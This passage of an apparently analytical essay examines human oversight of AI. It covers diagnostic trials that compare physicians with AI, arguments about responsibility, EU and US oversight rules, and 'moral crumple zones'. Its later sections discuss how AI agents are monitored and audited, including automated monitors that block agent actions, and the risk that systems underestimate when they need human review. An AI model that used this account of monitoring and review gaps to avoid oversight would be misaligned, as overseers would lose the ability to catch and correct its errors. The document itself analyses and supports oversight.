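Medicine is a good place to look for complementarity, because doctors have years of training and a reason to take care. It also has some of the largest performance gaps between AI and people. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which has a language model simulate a panel of experts.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the work, built the test by turning 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. A second language model, the "Gatekeeper", holds the case file and reveals a finding only when the doctor or the AI asks for it. The doctor or AI has to decide which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. This is harder than a multiple-choice exam and closer to what a doctor does.

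MAI-DxO was right in 83 per cent of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36 per cent with textbooks and online references and 22 per cent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent. The gap was smaller in another study of emergency diagnosis, where an OpenAI model scored 67 per cent and physicians 55 per cent, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

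The 36 per cent figure probably understates how well doctors can handle such patients in practice. The journal deliberately chooses unusual cases, and the participants were generalists working alone, who would normally refer a baffling patient to a specialist. The emergency cases are a fairer test of ordinary work, and the system still has a large lead on them.

These results compare doctors with the AI and do not show what they would achieve together, but the formula gives a rough idea of the possible gain. If physicians with references did as well on the 17 per cent of cases the AI missed as on the others, they would get 36 per cent of them right. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would then score 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.36 = 0.89. That is a worthwhile gain of 6 points, but it disappears if the physicians wrongly override just over 7 per cent of the AI's right answers. The assumption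 is also generous, because the cases the AI missed may be hard for physicians too.

Microsoft plans to study the system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the test will involve sorting patients by urgency in emergency waiting rooms. Researchers will compare the system's assessments with those physicians make independently, so this study, too, will not test how well the two work together.

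### Doctors working with an AI

In a randomised trial published in 2024, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half the physicians could use a language model as well as ordinary references, and the other half had only the references. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points above the group without it, so the physicians who used it gained almost nothing from a system that did much better than they did.

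One possible reason is that the physicians didn't know how to use the language model. A physician who asks a narrow question gets a narrow answer, while the researchers who tested the model alone gave it the whole case. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this obstacle by having 70 physicians paste each full case into a version of GPT-4 instructed to form its own opinion and set out where it agreed and disagreed with the physician's. Some physicians consulted the AI from the start. Others first wrote down their own answers, which the researchers also scored to measure how physicians did without AI.

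Physicians in the trial scored 75 per cent without the AI, 82 per cent when they consulted it second and 85 per cent when they consulted it first. The AI alone scored highest, at 87 per cent in the paper's results and 90 per cent in its abstract, although its lead over the physicians who used it could be due to chance. Physicians therefore clearly did better with the AI than without it, but there was no sign that the two together did better than the AI alone.

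If anything, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion did worse than those who consulted it first, scoring almost 9 points lower for the final diagnosis and next steps. This seems to count against advising people to record their own view first, but we can't tell from the score whether physicians used good judgement or deferred to the AI. When the AI is the stronger of the two, anything that makes people follow it more closely will raise their score, whether or not they have thought about its answer. Deferring to a weaker AI would be harmful.

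The transcripts suggest that the physicians' answers also influenced the AI, even though Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case before considering those answers. An AI that leans towards a physician's answer is less likely to correct it. Even so, after physicians saw the AI's analysis, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in only 12.

Trials elsewhere in medicine are few, and their results are uneven. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies up to June 2025. Scores for diagnosis and treatment plans improved by about 5 points with a language model, but this estimate came from two studies, and the predicted effect in a new setting ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Clinicians saved no time overall. Their notes improved in quality, but roughly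 a quarter to a third still contained factual errors. In studies that also tested the AI alone, adding a clinician did not always help.

The form of the advice may explain some of the variation. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment with radiology cases. Physicians who got a model's standard answer scored 5 points higher than those without advice, and those who got a list of possible diagnoses scored 2.5 points higher. Each of these differences could be due to chance, but other formats had a large effect. A model's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how much it will help a doctor.

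The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* agrees with Natarajan and colleagues that researchers should ask whether the AI helps the clinician. That is the right question if a clinician will make the decision anyway, but only a comparison with the AI alone can show what is lost by having the clinician decide.

### Pooling opinions

The best evidence that people and AI complement each other in diagnosis comes from groups in which nobody reviews anyone else's answer. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models on over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed the two were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI models. Adding a single AI model to a group of people improved accuracy, as did adding a person to a group of models.

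The explanation is that people and AI models tend to make different mistakes. Suppose an AI and two doctors vote on a yes-or-no question. The AI is right 90 per cent of the time, each doctor 80 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both doctors are right 64 per cent of the time, which settles the vote. Exactly one is right 32 per cent of the time, and the AI then has to side with that doctor. The majority is right in

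0.64 + 0.32 × 0.90 = 0.928

or about 93 per cent of cases, more than the AI alone. The doctors can be worse than the AI and still improve the result, as long as each is right more than 75 per cent of the time. Below that, the AI does better without them. If the doctors made the same mistakes as each other, they would always outvote the AI together, and the group would do no better than one doctor.

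With pooling, no one has to judge when to trust the AI, which is a reviewer's weak point. Pooling also avoids the anchoring that Everett and colleagues noticed, as long as everyone answers before seeing the other opinions. But several people have to work on every case, which is hard to arrange in a busy clinic, and the benefit shrinks if doctors come to rely on the same AI and start to share its mistakes.

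### What test scores leave out

All these studies measure performance on tasks that someone has prepared, and defenders of human involvement can fairly object that this leaves out much of what people do. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the physicians and the AI received the patient's history, examination findings and laboratory results after somebody had talked to the patient, pressed on the abdomen and decided what to write down. MAI-DxO has to request its information, but the answers still come from a file that doctors compiled. Dominic King, who leads the health unit at Microsoft AI, made a similar point about multiple-choice exams when he told Reuters that no patient had ever come to him "with a nice summary".

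This objection shows that the AI still depends on people to supply facts, but it is weaker support for letting those people overrule its conclusion. A clinician might examine the patient and leave the diagnosis to the AI, a division of labour of the kind that did well in the 2026 analysis. The case for letting the clinician overrule the AI is strongest when she has noticed something that isn't in the file, such as that the patient looks much sicker than the test results suggest.

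Even with a correct diagnosis, the best treatment can depend on what the patient fears most, as with anticoagulants. A benchmark that scores only the diagnosis does not measure whether a doctor finds this out, so it cannot show that doctors do so reliably or that an AI could not ask.

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. If the mistakes a person repairs are on average three times as harmful as those the person introduces, the break-even repair rate in the first example falls from 45 to 15 per cent. A reviewer could then lower a system's accuracy and still make it safer. But this has to be shown for each task, because people can also introduce the worst mistakes.

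The rarest harms are hard to measure. A dangerous error that occurs once in 1,000 cases has about a 74 per cent chance of never appearing in a test set of 304 cases. A high score on such a set therefore cannot show that an AI is safe to leave unsupervised, or that a reviewer would catch the error. The experiment with planted commands gives some reason to doubt that a reviewer would, since most testers approved a dangerous command that came among many harmless ones.

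Finally, a person may contribute by choosing the question. The 2024 meta-analysis could include only tasks that people and AI can each do alone, so, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, it misses tasks that neither could do without the other. In an experiment, the researcher has already decided what the problem is. A patient who comes in about a sore knee may really want to know whether he can keep his job, and a doctor who realises this helps him in a way that a score for diagnosis would not measure.

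MAI-DxO weakens this argument somewhat, because it chooses its own questions and tests within a case, and did this far more successfully than the physicians. But it had the advantage that every case was known to have a diagnosis. In a clinic, someone first has to decide whether the patient needs a diagnosis, since many people with a sore knee, for example, need only a few weeks of rest.

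## Why a person must answer for the decision

People also defend human oversight on moral grounds. Even if a doctor's review makes an AI's diagnoses no more accurate, someone has to answer for a diagnosis that harms a patient, and a machine cannot. This is a good reason to make some person or company answerable, but a much weaker reason to put a person in the loop for every decision, which European and American rules mostly do not require.

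### The argument from responsibility

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone must answer for a harmful decision.
2. Only a person or an organisation can answer for it.
3. It is fair to hold someone answerable only for what they could control.
4. Therefore, a person must have control over the decision.

The conclusion goes further than the premises, which imply only that a person or an organisation must have had some control. A company has a lot of control over its product before anyone uses it. It decides how to test the software, where to allow it and when to withdraw it. The argument requires a human in the loop only if the control must belong to an individual who has it at the moment of the decision, which is the point in dispute.

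Answering for a decision can also mean several things. If a bank's software wrongly refuses someone a loan, the bank may owe the applicant an explanation, a new decision or compensation, and a court might punish an employee who rigged the software. The bank can pay compensation whether or not anyone reviewed the application, but a court normally punishes individuals only for something they did wrong.

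### Responsibility gaps

It isn't obvious that somebody must answer for every harm a machine causes, since nobody has to answer for a lightning strike. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody can answer for what a machine does. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises the reasoning, manufacturers traditionally answer for defects in their products, but a machine that learns may act in ways they could not foresee or control, so society has to ban the machine or accept a "responsibility gap". *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes the later debate as one between fatalists, who think nothing can close the gap, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope with it.

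The deflationists seem right about compensation. A company cannot foresee each mistake a learning system will make, but it can expect some, estimate how many from tests, and decide whether to sell the product anyway. Punishment is harder to justify, because selling a well-tested product that later hurts someone is not usually a crime. The philosopher John Danaher describes a resulting "retribution gap", in which people want someone punished but nobody deserves it. Putting a person in the loop would fill that gap only by providing someone to punish, which is a poor reason to create the role.

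The machine cannot take the company's place, because it is not a legal person and usually owns nothing that a court could seize. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the harder case of an AI that has no identifiable owner and trades shares through bank accounts it controls itself. A court could perhaps seize the money, but there would be nobody to explain the trades. Alexa, Waymo's taxis and insulin pumps all have makers, so they do not raise this problem.

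### Responsibility without control

The premise about control holds for blame, but not for every kind of liability. If an employee carelessly injures someone while working, the employer generally has to compensate that person, even if the employer was miles away.

Blame usually requires knowledge as well as control, and an overseer may have little of either. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how restricting overseers' choices affects their sense of responsibility. They had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each emergency, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. One group could choose from six actions. For the other groups, an AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

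Participants with one action left made the best decisions but felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. The option to reject everything made little difference, since participants used it in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because it could not save the drone.

The researchers made the last flight crash whatever participants did, so that everyone would experience a failure before rating their responsibility. Participants with two or more available actions felt more responsible than those with one, although none of them could have prevented the crash. Feeling responsible is therefore poor evidence of having had control. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices", and argue that oversight based on such choices is neither effective nor morally responsible. The drone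 was simulated and the participants were not trained overseers, so professionals might respond differently.

A company can also be liable when nobody is in the loop. If a driverless taxi injures a cyclist, she can sue the company that runs it. Even when a person is at the controls, the manufacturer can be blamed, as happened with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains that a software error made the machine indicate that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians delivered another. The lawsuits were against the manufacturer, which had controlled the software.

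The company's liability deals with compensation, but there is another reason to involve people. A rejected loan applicant may want to explain her circumstances to a person who can change the result. But she needs that person only after the decision, and only if she objects to it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products, such as toys and medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the rule, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables its overseers to:

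- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

A person on the loop could do all of this, so Article 14 does not generally require a person in the loop. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which makes them a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. But EU or national law can waive the second check for police, migration, border control and asylum work, where a false match may deprive someone of their liberty.

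The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", but it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch.

None of this is binding yet. The oversight rules were to apply to sensitive uses from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It attributes the compliance problems behind the delay partly to late technical standards and the slow setup of national authorities. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company could therefore launch a hiring system in November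 2027 and keep it outside Article 14 as long as it avoids major design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

### Decisions "based solely" on automation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

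The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an employer could have someone click "approve" on each automated rejection of a job applicant and argue that a human had decided. European data protection authorities have tried to close it by requiring meaningful human involvement. Under guidance that Green (2022) discusses in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a token gesture is not enough, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further and ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

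A meaningful review is hard to prove from records, because a high rate of agreement, like that of Claude Code's users, may only mean that the software is usually right. A regulator would need to know what the reviewer looked at, how much time she had and whether she ever disagreed when the software was wrong.

### Weapons and "appropriate" judgement

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government explained in 2018 that the appropriate level can differ between weapons and between functions of the same weapon. A commander's decision about when, where and why to use a weapon can count as human judgement, so a weapon that then selects its own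 targets may comply.

The revised directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. Officials therefore exercise much of the human control when they approve a type of weapon, long before anyone fires it.

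The policy may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive, and a week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, concerned that a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit the judgement of commanders and operators. The Senate Armed Services Committee put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft defence bill for 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility". It is fair to hold a commander responsible for sending out a weapon whose limits she knew, but much less fair if hurried testing left those limits unknown.

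### When people cannot do the overseeing

Governments often rely on human review when they adopt AI. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, calls it the default in current American policy for the public sector, from the White House's national framework to state bills. Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. An agency can buy a flawed system, assign someone to check it, and blame that person when the system causes harm.

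In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, even though its maker kept the formula secret. The court allowed this partly because judges remained free to disagree with the scores. It also required written warnings about the program's limitations. But a judge who cannot see how the program reached a score has little basis for deciding when to disregard it, and a general warning does not identify which scores are wrong.

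Green's claim about people's abilities is too strong if it covers every task, since people improved on the AI at identifying birds in the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. It is more convincing as a claim about the burden of proof. Experienced people fail at oversight often enough that an agency should not assume its own reviewers will succeed. They fail partly because attention fades over many routine approvals.

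### What "humanwashing" means

Wilson and colleagues modelled the word "humanwashing" on "greenwashing", in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. A seller humanwashes a decision system by mentioning human involvement to make the system look as good as possible while leaving out its drawbacks. Presto did the opposite when it hid the workers who took its restaurant orders. A company may want investors to think its product needs no people and regulators to think people are in charge of it.

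The law can give companies a reason to say that a system has a human in the loop without explaining what that person does. Wilson and colleagues cite the GDPR, which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. The directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. In the United States, the FDA's exemption for software that advises clinicians creates a similar incentive, but it at least requires that clinicians be able to review the reasons for the advice.

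Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human is supposed to have on decisions and whether there is any evidence of it. If there is none, they think the claim is probably humanwashing. *Humanwashing* is a conceptual argument with no new data, so it shows that the practice is possible and sometimes profitable, but not how common it is. To find out, they propose surveying how often people override AI systems and closely observing how those people work.

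### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for an accident over which they had limited control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred from other readings that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but it later emerged that managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage set off the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

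In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The plane's angle then became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on other planes.

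American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flight the autopilot handles. Elish adds that an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the hand-over then goes wrong, the autopilot has still met the standard, so officially only the pilot can have failed.

The same pattern appeared after a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software misidentified her, and Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down shortly before the impact. Wamsley, in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*, reported that a prosecutor had concluded the company committed no crime. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with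 negligent homicide in 2020. Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reported that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

These operators were partly at fault, and Elish does not claim otherwise. The Air France pilots had enough time to recover, and Vasquez's job was to watch the road. But Uber had chosen to switch off the automatic braking and rely on a person to stay alert in a car that usually drove itself, which people are known to do badly. Operators may also blame themselves too much. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which operators blamed themselves for failures but shared the credit for successes with the team.

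The argument from responsibility therefore counts against many actual overseers. If people can fairly be held answerable only for what they could control, a company that wants a reviewer to be answerable must give her more than the title and an "approve" button. She also needs enough time and information to catch the mistake.

### Evidence that oversight works

Green would require agencies to justify their plans before they adopt an algorithm. An agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

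An agency could get such evidence by planting errors among ordinary cases. Suppose it wants to show that its reviewers catch at least 90 per cent of dangerous errors. If they catch 29 planted errors in a row, a lower rate is unlikely, because reviewers who catch exactly 90 per cent would do so less than 5 per cent of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused about one dangerous command in seven, so they would almost certainly have missed one of the first few planted errors.

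The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, and the agency would have to repeat the test because reviewers who are alert in their first week may not be after a year. Such testing is more work than completing a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers the same problem for the AI Act. An inspector can easily confirm that a system has a stop button, but has to watch people use the system to find out whether they press it in time.

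### Duties on companies

If reviewers fail the test, an agency or company can either stop using the system or run it without them and accept liability for the harm it causes. Liability gives a company a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent harm, which may be better software, a narrower use or a human reviewer who is good at the job. The company also remains liable when a reviewer has stopped paying attention.

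In Europe, a revised product liability directive covers software in products sold after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury or damaged property without proving that the manufacturer was careless, though they generally have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it would help someone injured by a faulty insulin pump but not someone rejected by a faulty hiring system.

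AI agents make it harder to decide which company should pay. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that no developer, deployer, user or third party has complete control over what an agent does. Courts can make several parties share the cost of an injury, but the victim first has to find out what happened. Requiring records of the agent's actions would help more with this than requiring someone to approve them.

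Making companies liable seems the better general rule, because it does not depend on an overseer's attention. Evidence about oversight matters most where money cannot repair the harm, such as a wrongful prison sentence or a death.

### Government statements in 2026

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in an appeal his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a British law on AI.

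Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, by China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

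Neither government has specified which decisions these promises cover, whether a person must approve an action or only be able to stop it, or who answers if the person fails. A commander who orders a mission and leaves the choice of targets to the weapon is "involved" in a military decision, and so is an officer who has half a second to veto a strike.

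## Whether human involvement is temporary or lasting

People do a much smaller share of the steps in writing software than they did two years ago, and AI is also taking over parts of AI research. Human involvement in individual steps therefore looks mostly temporary. The case for expecting people to keep setting goals and limits is stronger, and part of it does not depend on how capable AI becomes.

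### Three measures of involvement

Someone who claims that AI is shifting toward or away from human involvement may mean the share of steps people perform, the number of people who work around the system, or the stage at which they act. These can move in opposite directions.

Suppose ten translators at an agency handle 100 documents a day. The agency buys software that translates 95 per cent of documents by itself, cuts its prices and attracts 3,000 documents a day. People now translate only 5 per cent of the documents, but those 150 difficult ones take 15 translators, five more than before. If demand had only doubled, one translator would have been enough. Waymo could likewise need fewer answers from remote staff per ride and still hire more of them as its fleet grows.

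The share of steps is also a poor measure of how much work people do. Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's securities filing. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to the same report. An engineer who still wrote as much by hand as the average engineer produced in 2024 would be doing no less work, but would account for only about 2 per cent (1/45) of the current output per engineer.

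Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said "you need just as many software engineers" when Claude writes 90 per cent of the code. The engineers edit code, write the hardest parts and supervise the models. This is plausible for a company that can use almost unlimited amounts of software, but a company with a fixed amount to write could manage with fewer engineers.

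The volume of code is also a poor measure of output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but The Decoder called the real productivity gain unclear. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that a new model had raised their output about fourfold, according to gentic.news.

The stage at which people act has changed too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which the company calls an example of Amdahl's law. Under this law, speeding up one part of a process helps only as far as the other parts allow. If writing takes up a share *w* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, then

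overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *w*) + *w*/*s*)

Suppose writing takes 60 per cent of the time and review takes the rest. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the whole process becomes only about 2.2 times faster, since 1/(0.4 + 0.06) ≈ 2.2. Review's share of the time rises from 40 to 87 per cent (0.40/0.46). People now do fewer of the steps, but those steps take most of the time, so a company has a strong reason to automate review next.

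According to gentic.news, Anthropic considers it likely that people will keep setting the direction while firms of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. People would still be involved in the most important stage, but each unit of output would need at most a hundredth of the staff. Total employment would depend on the number of such firms.

### Reasons to expect people to stay

The broadest case for lasting involvement comes from *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, in which Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026) review 134 core studies. They describe a shift in AI research from pursuing full autonomy toward supporting human decisions. They argue that AI systems cannot yet provide the understanding of context, ethical judgement and accountability that high-stakes work requires. In their view, advances in deep learning have made people more important, because the resulting models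 are opaque, can hide biases and may fail on data unlike their training data.

The review cannot show how common this shift is, because it included only studies with explicit human involvement and would have excluded research on a system that needed none.

One of its examples is also out of date. In freestyle chess, where players could consult computers, the teams that worked best with their machines beat those with the best players or the best computers. Chess programs are now so strong that people rarely improve on their moves. A team of a person and a machine can therefore outperform either one alone for some years and then lose that advantage.

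Lazaros and colleagues make a stronger argument about systems that decide when to involve a person. A system that misjudges its own reliability may involve people less just when it needs more oversight. They therefore recommend limits that the system cannot change, such as compulsory human control of the riskiest decisions, rules set by outside bodies, and random audits. Higher average accuracy does not remove this problem, since a system can be right nearly always and still misjudge when it is likely to fail. But they also suggest using an independent AI model as a check, so part of their argument is for independent oversight, whether or not a person provides it.

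Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and two colleagues went further in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), arguing that the risks to people grow as users give up more control and that developers should instead build agents with limited autonomy. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by checking the warning against other systems.

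Their argument is about what developers should build, so it could be right even if every company ignored it. It also does not depend on AI being unreliable on average. If a mistake could start a nuclear war, even a tiny chance of one justifies waiting for a person. The argument is much weaker for an agent that tidies up code on a programmer's own computer, where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. Keeping a person in the loop also does not guarantee much control, as Mitchell and Ghosh themselves later argued in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

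The law can keep people involved after the technical reasons are gone. A software architect in military surveillance, one of the 18 practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, saw his country's law, which requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, as the real barrier to more autonomy. He expected the law to change quickly if a war broke out, so legal requirements may last for decades or end within weeks.

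In manufacturing, people can leave one stage of the work and remain at another. A production line may need nobody while it runs, but someone still has to change it when the factory begins making a different product. *Human-in-the-Loop* (Lantu, Lestari and Putri, 2026) reviews research on "dark factories", which are automated enough to run with the lights off, and examines how human expertise keeps them adaptable.

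### Why people cannot approve everything

Those who think human involvement is temporary point first to the growth in what AI can do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the AI evaluation group METR found Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure.

AI is also improving at judgement, which Anthropic has described as people's remaining advantage in research "for now". gentic.news reports that, in a comparison of possible next steps in research sessions, the best model's choice beat the human's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. People might have expected to keep making these choices themselves, though choosing the next step is a smaller decision than choosing which problem to work on.

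The other reason is scale. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Reviewing a billion decisions at 20 seconds each would take some 35,000 people about a month of full-time work. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents in the near future, assuming they run on cheap models. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will deploy agents by the thousands and reports that security specialists do not always recommend a human in the loop.

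*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* reports that the burden of checking AI's work falls on people and is growing faster than their capacity to do it. The move to a human on the loop, which many practitioners expect, is "currently exceptional". None of the 18 people interviewed said that their organisation had gone further and left people only to set goals, limits and rules for exceptions. The researchers chose the interviewees for variety, so their answers cannot show how many companies are making the change.

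At Anthropic, software now does most of the checking. One monitor checks AI agents' actions before they happen, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. Another checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People read the 50 or so with the highest priority. For most of the agents' actions, human review is closer to an audit than to approval.

Unlike approval, random audits do not have to grow with the amount of work. Suppose agents make a harmful mistake in one task out of 1,000. If auditors check *n* tasks at random, the chance that their sample contains no such mistake is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to about 5 per cent when *n* is 3,000. They need to check about that many whether the agents complete a million tasks or a billion. At ten minutes each, 3,000 checks would take 500 hours, about a month's work for three people.

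Scale therefore rules out having a person approve every action, but it leaves room for other kinds of oversight, such as audits. Audits, however, take place after the action, would almost certainly miss a disaster that happens once in a billion tasks, and work only if the auditor can recognise a mistake.

That last condition may become harder to meet. In the interviews, a practitioner in financial software said senior engineers had become much more productive with AI, while junior engineers, who lacked the knowledge to check its work, had become less effective. If companies stop training junior engineers, they may run out of people who can review the code. Human involvement could then decline because nobody was able to do the review, even if AI's work still needed checking.

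### What the figures from late 2026 measure

Figures published in the autumn of 2026 seem to conflict. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions, and estimated that Claude led about 26 per cent of its AI research and development. Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). In November the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none met the group's standard for employees on any task.

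| Figure | What it counts | Can a person have taken part? |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% at Anthropic | Code contributions that Claude wrote | Yes, by requesting, directing or reviewing the code |
| 26% at Anthropic | Research and development work that Claude led | Yes, as a supervisor |
| 88% at Google DeepMind | Code changes that a person steered or contributed to | Yes, by definition |
| None at Epoch | Tasks on which a model's own work met the staff standard | No |

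The two figures about code are compatible. If an engineer asks for a feature, rejects the first version and accepts the second, AI has written every line and a person has steered the change. Google DeepMind itself reported that AI wrote most of its production code. Its 88 per cent figure does not measure how much steering each change needed, which could have been a single sentence or a week of discussion.

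Anthropic's 26 per cent covers a wider range of work. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. More than 90 per cent of the work was rated as collaboration or higher, but none was rated as fully autonomous.

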